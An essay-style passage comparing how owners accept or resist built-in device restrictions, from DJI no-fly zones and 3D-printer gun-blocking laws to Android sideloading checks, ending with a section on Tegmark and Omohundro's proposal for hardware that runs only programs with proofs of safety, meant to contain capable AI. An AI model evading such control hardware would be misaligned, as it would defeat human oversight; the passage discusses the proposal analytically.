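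Fortune (2015) described a "mandatory" December update for DJI drones in the United States and Europe. DJI was working with Airmap, which supplied airspace data, to add temporary restrictions such as those over sports stadiums. A drone had recently crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament.

DJI controlled the map and could change it through software updates. Pilots could unlock some zones themselves after verifying their identity, but for the strictest zones they had to send DJI proof of permission and wait. A map can show that an airport is closed to drones in general, but not that a particular pilot has a contract to inspect the runway. Fortune gave the similar example of an airline that wants to use drones for its own checks. DJI later said that waiting for an unlock had delayed commercial pilots and public safety agencies.

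On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking drone flights in no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots warnings they can dismiss. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would use official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and that the former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". DJI argued that this matched the regulatory principle of "the operator bearing final responsibility", according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

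American politics may also have influenced DJI's decision, but it can hardly have been the main reason. Some American officials wanted to ban the company's drones, and heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raises the possibility that DJI no longer wished to help secure American airspace. But according to the same article, DJI had already made the change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, a year before it did so in the United States.

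DJI also linked the change to Remote ID, an FAA requirement that most drones broadcast their identity and location. Police can use the signal to find a pilot who breaks the rules. The company told Hunterbrook that it had given the authorities the tools to enforce existing rules. The drone no longer prevents an illegal flight, but police have a better chance of punishing the pilot afterwards.

The trade press was mostly critical of DJI's decision to remove geofencing. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* expressed surprise that DJI had made illegal flights easier just after one of its drones hit a "Super Scooper" aircraft that was dropping water on the Los Angeles wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision might cast doubt on whether some pilots could follow the rules. Hunterbrook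 warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need their own defences against drones.

The wildfire collision is ambiguous evidence, though, because it happened a few days before the American update, when the old system was still in place and failed to prevent it. Emergency services had reasons to favor either policy, since a stray drone can ground a firefighting aircraft and a locked drone can delay a rescue team.

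Regulators did not prevent the update. The FAA had never required manufacturers to block flights, and European rules require many drones to warn their pilots about restricted zones but not to stop them from entering. According to DroneXL (2025), the update shifted more responsibility to operators, who had not needed to campaign for the change or hack anything. The company voluntarily removed a public-safety restriction that it had introduced voluntarily.

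### 3D printers and firearm parts

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or another material. The owner designs or downloads a model, and a program called a slicer divides it into layers and turns them into movement instructions. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, carries out the instructions. Some people print guns or gun parts without serial numbers, which police have trouble tracing.

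In 2026, legislators in New York, Washington and California proposed requiring 3D printers to inspect every model and refuse to print firearms or certain firearm parts. The check could be built into the firmware, or the printer could accept instructions only from an approved slicer that contains the check. Either way, the authorities would set the standard, manufacturers would update the detection software, and owners would have no say in what it blocks.

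| State | What printers would have to refuse | Outcome by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and parts that convert a gun to automatic fire | Signed on 27 May, but a working group must first consider it feasible |
| California | Firearms and machine-gun conversion devices | Signed on 26 September, but an industry standard must first show that it is feasible |
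| Washington | Firearms and illegal firearm parts | Died in committee by 12 March |

#### Two laws that may never take effect

New York passed its printer law as part of a state budget bill (LegiScan, *NY S09005*). The law also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*). A working group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. If the group decides that blocking is not feasible, the state need not write rules unless the group later changes its mind. The law also allows the state to build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized firearms, for companies that develop detection software.

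California made its law conditional on a technical standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking firearm prints. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to two years to set requirements, and the limit on sales starts a year after that. A standard found in July 2027 could mean restrictions by mid-2030. If there is none by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

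The legislature had removed much of California's 3D printer gun-blocking bill, AB 2047, by the time *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) announced its signing. Earlier versions required manufacturers to certify every model and set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). The June version also made it a crime to disable the block in order to manufacture firearms (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). The final law doesn't include that crime, though making a gun without the required licence remains illegal.

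Existing printers are exempt, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). The law would not require owners to modify them. But it bans selling printers without the block and makes no exception for second-hand machines, whereas the June version exempted private sales of older printers. Unless the department adds an exception, owners might be unable to sell their old printers.

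Washington's failed proposal, House Bill 2321, was stricter. Its definition of a detection algorithm was close to the one in the other two states, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), but it also required a block that a user "with significant technical skill" could not defeat. Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* reports penalties of up to five years in prison and $15,000 for selling a printer without one. The bill would have applied from July 2027, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321*.

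Washington instead passed House Bill 2320, which regulates people who make guns with 3D printers. The Governor's Office lists it as signed on 24 March. Colorado also chose to regulate conduct. These laws don't affect other owners' printers, but police can usually enforce them only after someone has printed a gun or started to.

#### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

A printer can compare a file with a library of known gun designs. Exact matching is reliable but misses slightly altered designs. Comparing shapes catches more of these, but also more harmless objects that resemble gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF gives the examples of ordinary pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger that might look like a part for converting a rifle to automatic fire (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*).

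Central banks can put a watermark on every note, but the designer of an illegal gun part has no reason to label it. It is also hard to tell a part's purpose from its shape. *C3PO* (2018), a collection of designs for testing detection methods, includes a rubber-band gun, prop guns and a gun-shaped key-chain. A picture-matching program could easily mistake these for weapons, and could miss a real component that looks like a plain tube.

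An early paper, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018), trained a small neural network, a program that learns to classify images from examples, and reported an error rate of 1.84 percent on its own test images. If a printer wrongly refused that share of harmless jobs, an owner who printed 100 objects a year would face about two false refusals a year. At the same rate of use, the roughly three million printers that Lieb's article reports worldwide would produce about 5.5 million false refusals a year.

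If one job in 10,000 were a gun part and the system caught every one, it would still refuse about 180 harmless jobs for each gun part. This estimate only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the 1.84 percent covers all the network's errors in one experiment, and a modern system could do better or worse on the files people actually print. A manufacturer could also refuse fewer harmless jobs by letting more gun parts through.

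The June version of California's bill would have required standards for both kinds of error. The final law calls for "minimum performance standards" but does not mention false refusals, so the department will have to decide whether to limit them.

#### What sponsors and owners said

Everytown for Gun Safety, the group that sponsored California's bill, argued that the state had to stop people from printing guns. It cited arrests of teenagers with printed weapons and reported that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns had risen by about 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. That increase supports the claim that the problem is growing, though it may have started from a small number. Everytown also said the technology to block printing guns already exists, and an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology was ready for this use.

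Opponents disputed this. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the bill a "phantom regulation" because printing professionals said the technology could not be built. The California Rifle and Pistol Association argued that criminals would alter their files or buy printers in another state. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, supported the legislation in both states but told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

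Many objections had nothing to do with gun rights. In *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026), Fabbaloo raised concerns that printers would have to stay online to receive new lists of forbidden designs, which some industrial users cannot allow, and that owners could no longer use open-source printers or slicing software. EFF warned that the mandates would tie owners to the vendor's software and create a system that other governments could use for censorship. In *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, Thubron also raised the concern that manufacturers would send private designs to remote servers for inspection.

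The sponsors' case is strongest for a teenager who downloads a well-known design and lacks the skill or patience to change it, and weaker for a determined seller of illegal guns. Both laws sensibly leave the technical dispute to experts, but this means nobody yet knows how owners will behave. No owner has had a print refused under either law, so the protests are evidence of what people expect.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

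In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because other customers were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by running calculations on their computers. In February, the chip maker Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and in May it announced versions of several other models that also limited mining.

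Nvidia split the rule that slowed mining across the card's chip, its firmware and the driver software on the PC, and only Nvidia could change it. Games ran normally. Mining was lawful, and Nvidia was trying to ration a scarce product rather than prevent a crime.

Miners overcame the limit on the first card in March 2021 and on most of the range by May 2022. Ethereum stopped rewarding this kind of mining in September 2022, so the limit no longer had much purpose.

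Many gamers liked the aim but doubted that it would work, and graphics cards kept selling far above their list prices in 2021. Some buyers objected in principle to a seller deciding which calculations their card could perform. Critics also pointed out that Nvidia had introduced separate cards for miners, which gave the company a second product to sell but would be no use to gamers second-hand.

The mining limit was meant to help gamers who had not yet found a card. It did nothing for a gamer who already had one, and if she mined overnight to recover some of the price, it cost her money. We can't tell from sales how much buyers minded, because the shortage left them little choice.

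### Benchtop DNA synthesisers

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies. Many compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make short pieces of DNA itself, which avoids these checks unless the manufacturer builds similar ones into the machine.

In 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance recommending that manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers build in screening for dangerous sequences, vet buyers, and make the machines log what they produce. A 2024 White House framework would have put more pressure on manufacturers by telling federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The British government published voluntary guidance,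 which also covers benchtop machines, in October 2024.

The software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern and can stop the job or send it to a human reviewer. Storing the list in the machine lets the laboratory work offline, but the list may become outdated. If the machine instead sends the sequence to a server, the manufacturer can keep the list current, but laboratories may worry about revealing confidential research, so some screening services encrypt the request. In each design, the manufacturer or the screening service controls the screening rule.

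Related organisms share many genes, so screening can flag a harmless sequence because it resembles a dangerous one. It will also flag sequences from a dangerous virus when the laboratory has permission to study it. Staff at a DNA company can resolve such cases by asking the customer. Benchtop machines have the same problem, but people buy them largely to avoid waiting for a delivery, so a review that takes days would remove much of their advantage. No good public figures exist on how often built-in screening refuses legitimate work.

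Established DNA companies have broadly supported screening. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened voluntarily since 2009, and common rules would stop competitors from saving money by skipping it. Laboratories have raised concerns about confidentiality, cost and delay, but they have not organised a campaign like the farmers' campaign against Deere. They already work under safety committees and permits, so one more check is less of a change for them than for a hobbyist with a 3D printer. Their cooperation is also largely untested, because few laboratories rely on machines with strict built-in screening.

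### How often, how visibly and to how many?

| Restriction | False refusals | Visibility | Owners affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection | Probably rare, and mostly of lawful pictures of money | Hidden until someone copies a note | Many owners have it, but few notice |
| DJI's no-fly limits | Common for pilots with permission to work in restricted zones | Shown on the map in the app | Most DJI pilots, especially those near airports |
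| Firearm blocking in printers | Unknown | Public before anyone has used it | Future buyers in two states, if the laws take effect |
| Nvidia's mining limit | All the mining it slowed was lawful | Announced at launch | Buyers of limited cards, but mainly those who mined |
| DNA screening | Unknown, but likely where genes are similar | Clear whenever the machine stops a job | Relatively few laboratories |

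Banknote detection and DJI's geofencing were both voluntary and served the public. But a copier's owner rarely has a lawful reason to reproduce money, while an inspector or a rescue team may need to fly in a restricted zone every week. False refusals can therefore be rare on average and still seriously burden a small group. People in that group are also more likely to complain, because each refusal takes up their working time.

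Owners can object to a restriction they know about even if it never wrongly refuses them a job. Photoshop users objected when they discovered the banknote check, although few of them needed to edit pictures of money. Owners of 3D printers objected before any printer had refused a job. They feared false refusals, but they also disliked the prospect of surveillance and of losing their open-source software. A perfectly accurate detector would address only the fear of false refusals.

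Owners may also tolerate a refusal more easily if someone can correct it quickly. DJI offered pilots a way to unlock a zone, but pilots also complained about the wait. California's printer law gives owners no right to appeal when a machine rejects a harmless part, though the state could add one when it writes the rules.

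## Does the beneficiary explain acceptance, or do cost, choice and trust?

The simplest version of Gilmore's forecast is that people accept hardware that protects them and resist hardware that protects others from them. It fits anti-theft locks, which people accepted, and Keurig's coffee brewer, which they resisted. It doesn't fit the seat-belt interlock, which drivers disconnected although it protected them, or the banknote check in copiers, which owners have left alone for twenty years although it mainly serves the public.

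Four other explanations could account for the same cases. One is daily inconvenience, including false refusals, since the interlock interrupted every trip and the banknote check interrupts almost nobody. Another is choice, because an owner who can decline or override a restriction has less reason to fight it. Owners may also care more about who controls a restriction than about who benefits, as the anger over Microsoft's copies of BitLocker keys suggests. The fourth is visibility, because people can't object to a restriction they never notice. These explanations overlap. A lock that often refuses lawful jobs is also hard to miss, so we can't tell from such a case whether the refusals or the visibility mattered.

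### How people react to losing a freedom

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a general theory of how people respond to restrictions. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, the theory assumes that people want autonomy and try to restore a freedom when they sense that someone is threatening or removing it. Brehm called this motivation reactance. In his theory, it is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person, and it does not arise over a freedom she never thought she had.

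The theory is about the loss of a freedom, regardless of who benefits, so it can explain why drivers fought a device that protected them. It also suggests why farmers, who had always repaired their own tractors, fought Deere, while most console buyers did not mind being unable to run their own software, since few had ever expected to.

In 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned phosphate detergents to reduce water pollution. In an early test, the marketing researcher Michael Mazis compared consumers there with consumers in Tampa, where shops still sold the detergents. Miami residents rated phosphate detergents more highly than Tampa residents did. The ban seems to have made the detergents more attractive, although the two cities may have differed in other ways.

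Recent tests mostly use messages. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived threat to their freedom scored 0.375 to 0.486 standard deviations higher on reactance. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomised trial with 4,013 participants, found that advice videos made people feel more threatened than a placebo did. Viewers also felt more threatened when a mother gave the advice than when a doctor did, which suggests that resistance to a request can depend on who makes it.

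These effects are fairly consistent, but they transfer poorly to hardware, because a lock may stop its owner every morning while a viewer can forget an irritating video within minutes. The coefficients also measure feelings, so they are weak evidence of how many owners would pay a mechanic to remove a device.

People may also object less to a restriction once it is certain. In experiments published in 2012, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect and others that it might still fail. The first group viewed the limit more favourably, while the second became more hostile to it. Protests before a restriction takes effect may therefore overstate later opposition. But drivers and truck owners kept fighting restrictions that were already in force, perhaps because they could still disconnect the hardware.

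### Fairness, effectiveness and trust

Studies of public support for taxes and laws offer a closer comparison to a hardware mandate than studies of videos do. *Limiting support for environmental policies* (Bergquist, 2024) builds on a meta-analysis of 89 datasets from 33 countries, with nearly 120,000 participants. In that analysis, perceived fairness and effectiveness best predicted support for climate taxes and laws, and demographic differences hardly mattered.

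The correlation with fairness is hard to interpret, because people who already like a tax may call it fair for that reason. *The Acceptability of Food Policies* leaves fairness out of its list of causes, noting that "fair" and "acceptable" can be synonyms. Bergquist tried to solve this problem with experiments in which he showed Americans one of four versions of a tax, chosen at random, and asked whether they would support it.

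| Version of the tax | Plastics tax, 395 people | Carbon tax, 1,398 people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison version | 59.1% support | 61.4% support |
| More costly | 10 points lower, not statistically significant | 15.5 points lower |
| Ineffective | 28 points lower | 7.2 points lower, just short of significance |
| Unfair | 47 points lower | 54.8 points lower |

Only 23 of the 351 people who saw the unfair carbon tax supported it. Unfairness reduced support the most in both experiments, but the order of cost and ineffectiveness differed between them. The ranking also depends on how extreme each version was. In Bergquist's first experiment, the costly tax raised prices by 100 percent, and the unfair one made citizens and the poor pay 75 percent of the tax. A milder imbalance would probably have reduced support less. People also rated the costly tax as less fair than the ineffective one, so the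 experiments did not fully separate the effect of cost from that of unfairness.

A further experiment with 495 people in the United States, Britain and India tested the effects of unfair shares and an unfair procedure separately. Unfair shares cut support by 56.5 points, while an unfair procedure cut it by 8.6 points, which was not statistically significant. People who saw unfair shares also trusted the policymakers less and expected the tax to achieve less, so trust and perceived effectiveness may partly result from fairness.

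These results count against the simple hypothesis that the beneficiary explains acceptance. About six in ten Americans supported a carbon tax, which costs them money largely for other people's benefit, when corporations and the rich would pay most of it. Owners of restricted hardware may also care less about whether they personally benefit than about whether the burden falls on the right people. A farmer who loses a day of harvest to a faulty emissions sensor can reasonably feel that the burden has fallen on the wrong person. But Bergquist's participants answered a question about a hypothetical tax and had nothing to install or disable, so the study measured acceptance, not compliance.

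*The role of race and scientific trust* compared Americans' support for several COVID-19 restrictions in March 2020. People with the most trust in science were 15 to 34 percentage points more likely than those with the least to support each of six restrictions, including school closures and bans on large gatherings. Greater trust in institutions and elected officials was associated with increases of only 3 to 6 points, and only for some restrictions. These are correlations from an emergency, but they suggest that owners may care whether engineers or politicians chose a device's rule. They tell us less about companies, which control most of the restrictions on consumer devices.

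### Does opposition fade?

Support can change once people have lived with a restriction. Stockholm charged cars for crossing into or out of its inner city during a trial from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Before the trial, roughly a third of residents supported the charge, but about 53 percent of the city's voters backed it in a referendum that September. By 2011, support was around 70 percent. Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge.

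This is a before-and-after comparison in one city, so it can't show which part of the experience made people more accepting. They may have enjoyed the emptier roads, found that the charge cost them less than they had feared, or got used to it. Drivers also still had the option of paying to enter the city.

Experience with the seat-belt interlock had the opposite effect, and Congress soon repealed the requirement. Familiarity probably makes people more willing to accept a restriction when its benefit is easy to see and it causes less trouble than they expected. A hardware lock that blocked lawful work every week would not meet the second condition, however long owners had lived with it.

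### Google's check on Android developers

Android phones have long let their owners install apps from outside Google's store, a practice called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, wherever they distributed them. Jacobs writes in *Android won't kill sideloading after all* that a developer must supply a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and sometimes government identification. Software on the phone checks whether an app comes from a registered developer.

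Google presents the check as protection for the phone's owner. Its *Let's talk security* says the rules are meant to defend against bad actors, "not to limit choice". Android Authority's *Android's new developer verification rollout begins, sideloading changes are next* reports that Google's internal analysis found malware was over 90 times more common in sideloaded apps than in Google's own store. That would be a strong reason for some kind of check, but a ratio doesn't show how many owners encounter malware, and outsiders can't easily verify it. Google also cites a survey in which 57 percent of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, but that figure includes scams that no check on apps could prevent.

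Opponents mostly object to the control Google would gain. EFF warned that registration could give Google a new way to maintain its app-store monopoly, just as a court was ordering it to stop punishing developers who used rival stores. More than 40 organisations, including the email provider Proton and the Tor Project, signed an open letter against the plan, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. The campaign Keep Android Open argues that owners bought an open device and Google is now changing it without their consent. The campaign's claim that the update "irrevocably blocks" owners from choosing their software is no longer accurate, because Google added an override.

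#### A one-day override

Google announced the override in November 2025, after criticism from developers and open-source groups. As Google describes the process, the owner turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching her. She restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms the change with her fingerprint, face or PIN. She can then install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, although the phone still shows a warning.

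This is a practical response to Schoen's problem, in which a fraudster talks an owner into switching off a safeguard. The restart cuts off a caller who is coaching her, and the delay gives her time to think. Google treats her as a possible adversary for a day, then lets her install the app. A fraudster could still call back the next day, and the delay may also hold up an honest owner who needs the app immediately. She can avoid the wait by installing it from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, but many owners would not know how.

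#### Registered apps and angry readers

The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). At first they applied only to apps from Google Play and the stores of six phone makers, including Samsung and Xiaomi (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Google (2025) had originally planned to cover any app installed on a certified phone in those countries.

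The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 and will reach all sources of apps over several months. It will cover phones running Android 7 or newer (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*), so the restriction will apply to many phones that people bought years before Google announced it.

Google says that registered apps make up over 99 percent of installations worldwide. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, remarks that the rest is a small number "unless the app is yours". The rest could still affect a larger share of owners. If one installation in a hundred involved an unregistered app and these were spread evenly, an owner who installed 50 apps would have about a 40 percent chance of installing at least one, though in practice they are probably concentrated among enthusiasts. The 99 percent figure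 is also evidence that developers have adopted registration, but not that they approve of it, since without it they would lose the normal way to reach customers.

Reader polls show strong opposition to Android's new sideloading restrictions, but the readers are unusual. In Android Authority's *Survey shows most of you don't like Android's new sideloading restrictions*, 47.8 percent of nearly 8,000 votes went to the view that the new process makes Android less open and hurts power users, and 31.2 percent to the view that Google's aim was understandable but the process was overkill. Only 18.2 percent went to the view that the extra security was worth the trouble. In another of the site's polls, about 43 percent of 3,661 respondents said they regularly sideloaded apps. That is very unlikely to be true of phone owners in general, and Android Authority seemed to recognise this when it described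 the result as what it would expect of its audience.

Some critics objected to the delay and others to the principle. Android Authority's *Survey shows something bigger than sideloading is bothering Android users* quotes one reader who sometimes needed to sideload an app urgently for work and threatened to stop buying Android phones. Another liked the plan, as long as owners could leave the permission on indefinitely after the wait. Several feared Google would add more restrictions later. In a September 2026 poll of just under 2,200 voters, 47.5 percent said sideloading was always worth the hassle, and 36.6 percent said it was for certain apps (Android Authority's *Google is making sideloading harder, but Android fans aren’t giving it up* (2026)). Many voters had not yet encountered the new process.

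A petition against the rules had more than 318,500 signatures by November 2026. That is a lot for a technical dispute, but it is about one signature for every 10,000 of the over three billion Android devices in use.

The override did not satisfy the campaigners, who do not trust Google to keep offering it. Google delivers the override through Google Play Services, which it can update without updating the operating system. Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS* quotes the campaigners' complaint that Google could therefore restrict or remove the override at any time. Whether ordinary owners share this distrust will be easier to judge in 2027, when the check reaches apps from outside the big stores.

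### Anti-cheat software in online games

An online shooting game is not much fun if opponents use software that aims their guns for them or shows them players behind walls, so game companies put anti-cheat software on each player's PC. Some cheats run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where ordinary programs can't detect them, so some anti-cheat programs run there too. Vanguard, which Riot Games introduced with its shooter *Valorant* in 2020, starts when the computer starts. On Windows 11 it also requires secure boot and TPM. Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, uses remote attestation to verify both.

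Each player accepts a restriction on her own PC and benefits from the same restriction on everyone else's. The game company also benefits, because players who meet too many cheaters may leave. The simple hypothesis that the beneficiary explains acceptance gives no clear prediction here, since the restriction both restrains and protects honest players.

Players say they want protection from cheaters. In a 2018 survey of more than 9,000 gamers in six countries, Irdeto found that 77 percent said they would be likely to stop playing a multiplayer game if they thought others were cheating. Irdeto had a commercial interest in that result because it owns the copy-protection company Denuvo and sells anti-cheat software. People who say they would quit a game also often keep playing.

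Players' choices are better evidence. *Counter-Strike* players can use the official servers of the game's developer, Valve, whose anti-cheat software runs outside the kernel. Millions have also signed up with FACEIT, an independent competition platform that requires a kernel-level program. Some joined for stronger opponents or rankings, but they could have played the same game without the more intrusive software.

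Sales are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Electronic Arts required secure boot for the PC version of *Battlefield 6* in October 2025 and sold more than seven million copies across all platforms in three days. That total includes console players, who did not have to change any settings, and it doesn't show how many PC players didn't buy the game because of the requirement. The game's technical director, Christian Buhl, said before the release that he wished the game didn't need secure boot, because the requirement prevented some people from playing.

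The burdens fall mainly on small groups of players. Electronic Arts blocked Linux players from *Apex Legends* in late 2024 because it considered Linux a route for cheats, although many of those players were honest. The same year, Activision admitted that someone had exploited its anti-cheat system to get innocent *Call of Duty* players banned, but said this had affected only a small number of accounts.

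Anti-cheat software can also create security risks for people who never installed it. In 2022, ransomware attackers used a driver from the anti-cheat system of *Genshin Impact* to switch off antivirus software. They installed the driver themselves, so the victim did not need to have the game.

Players have known about these programs for years. After complaints in 2020, Riot added an icon that shows when Vanguard is running and lets players switch it off, though they must restart the computer before playing again. Since 2024 Valve has required games on its Steam shop to disclose kernel-level anti-cheat software. Many people who read the notice, or could have read it, still bought the game. A restrictive program can therefore stay in use even when people know about it.

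### Eleven restrictions compared

Cost here means the trouble that a typical owner has in ordinary use. Visibility means how likely she is to notice the restriction.

| Restriction | Main beneficiary | Controller | Cost | Owner's choice | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-theft phone lock | Owner | Owner and phone maker | Low | Can switch it off | Low | Widely kept |
| Payment chip | Cardholder and bank | Bank | Low | Almost none | Low | Accepted |
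| Game console lock | Console maker | Console maker | Low | Can buy a PC instead | Low | Very high sales |
| Banknote check | Public | Central banks | Very low | None | Very low | In use since 2004 |
| Anti-cheat software | Players and game company | Game company | Low for most | Can play other games | High | Widely used despite complaints |
| Keurig's pod reader | Keurig | Keurig | High | Can buy another brewer | High | Bad reviews and falling sales |
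| Deere's repair locks | Deere and dealers | Deere | High when a machine fails | None | High | Lawsuits and settlements |
| Seat-belt interlock | Driver and passengers | Regulator and carmaker | High | None | High | Often disconnected, then repealed |
| Diesel emissions controls | Public | Regulator and manufacturer | High | None | High | A large minority removed them, and the government loosened enforcement |
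| DJI's no-fly limits | Public | DJI | Low for most, high for some professionals | Could request an unlock | High | DJI withdrew them |
| Android developer check | Owner or Google, depending on whom one asks | Google | Low for most | Override after a day | High for enthusiasts | Not yet settled |

Five of the restrictions survived without much resistance, five ran into serious trouble, and the Android check is undecided. The simple hypothesis correctly predicts six of the ten settled cases. It fails for the interlock, which protected the people who rejected it, and for console locks and the banknote check, which people tolerated although both restrain owners largely to benefit others. It makes no clear prediction for anti-cheat software, which restrains and protects the same players.

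The burden a restriction puts on ordinary users matches the outcome in nine of the ten cases. The exception is DJI, which removed its limits even though they seldom bothered an ordinary hobbyist. Visibility also matches the outcome in nine cases, the exception being anti-cheat software, which is well known but has survived. Most of the burdensome restrictions were also conspicuous, so only these two cases can separate the explanations. DJI supports visibility, while anti-cheat software supports burden. Anti-cheat software is probably the better guide, since DJI's customers had not forced it to give up its limits. A restriction can apparently be well known and still survive if it rarely gets in the way and its users see what they gain.

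Choice explains acceptance less well, because owners could not switch off four of the five accepted restrictions and still use the product for the same purpose. An override might still matter a great deal when a restriction imposes a heavy daily burden, but none of the ten cases combines such a burden with an easy way to decline.

Trust is harder to score because nobody has asked the same questions about all these controllers. Companies and public authorities have both had successes and failures, so the type of controller alone explains little. The disputes over BitLocker and Android show that distrust can cause complaints even when a restriction obviously benefits the owner, but they are not evidence that many owners switch a protection off for that reason.

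The ten cases are a small, hand-picked sample. Famous failures attract lawsuits, studies and news coverage, while thousands of restrictions that nobody minds leave little trace. Knowing that people fought a restriction also makes it easy to judge it costly. Replacing the console with a printer that rejects rival ink would change the scores. The outcomes also differ in kind, since they include sales, lawsuits, tampering and repeal. Diesel controls count as a failure here, although the EPA found tampering in only a minority of pickups.

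## Whom would hardware that blocks unsafe AI actions serve?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed hardware for powerful AI that would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program is safe. Such hardware would block every program by default, whereas a seat-belt interlock or a banknote check blocks only one kind of act.

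Proponents of hardware that runs only proven programs fear that a very capable AI, or a malicious person using one, would find any gap in ordinary safeguards. No AI can prove a false theorem, however clever it is, so they would rather rely on proof than on training AI to behave well. The drawback is that owners can't run unproven programs on their own hardware.

### Programs that carry their own proof

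The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that running it satisfies a specification. A specification is a precisely written rule, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A provable contract uses secure hardware to check that an action meets a specification before permitting it. Compliant hardware is any device that a provable contract governs. A meta-contract is a rule about contracts, such as a voting procedure for changing them or a requirement that they follow local law.

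Suppose a company wants to run a new booking program on a data-centre chip.

1. Whoever sets the standard writes the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want society to agree on it and people to keep control of it, with AI helping to spot omissions.
2. The company's AI writes the program and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The company submits the program and the proof together, and a small checking program goes through the proof step by step.
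4. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the program. The operating system can remember the result, so later runs need no new check.
5. If the proof is missing or contains an error, the chip does not run the program. The company has to change the program or find another proof.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, because the checker only has to read the finished proof, while the number of possible proofs to search grows exponentially with their length. If each symbol could take two values, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of 40 symbols. A prover that could work on each half of 20 symbols separately would have to search only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. Good programmers already divide their work like this, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do the same with proofs. One existing checker is about 300 lines long, so people can inspect it themselves and don't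 have to trust the AI that found the proof.

Secure boot also checks a program before running it, but it decides based on who signed the program. A proof check depends on what the program does, so an owner could run software she wrote herself without the manufacturer's permission. She would still need a proof, and the hardware would refuse a safe program without one. Most false refusals would therefore come from undiscovered proofs and overly strict specifications.

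Today's AI models would fail this test. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify easily, and want to convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code that can come with a proof. They acknowledge that an AI may be able to write its own knowledge as code only once it is about as capable as people, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, they propose having a second AI examine the first one's internal workings and extract the code. If governments required compliant chips before either method worked, the chips would not run current language models, however well those models behaved.

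### Chips, DNA machines and drones

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the proposal with terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Compliant hardware could stop them at several points. Data-centre chips would not run an uncertified AI program, and without a proof of safety the DNA machine would not work and the drones would not take off. Chip factories would also not sell AI chips without these checks.

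Proof suits the data-centre chip best, because the question there is what a program can do. With the DNA machine and the drone, safety also depends on the physical world. A proof can establish that a DNA sequence is not on a list of dangerous ones, but an unlisted sequence may still be harmful. A proof that a drone's route avoids an airport gives little assurance if someone has fed its position sensor false signals.

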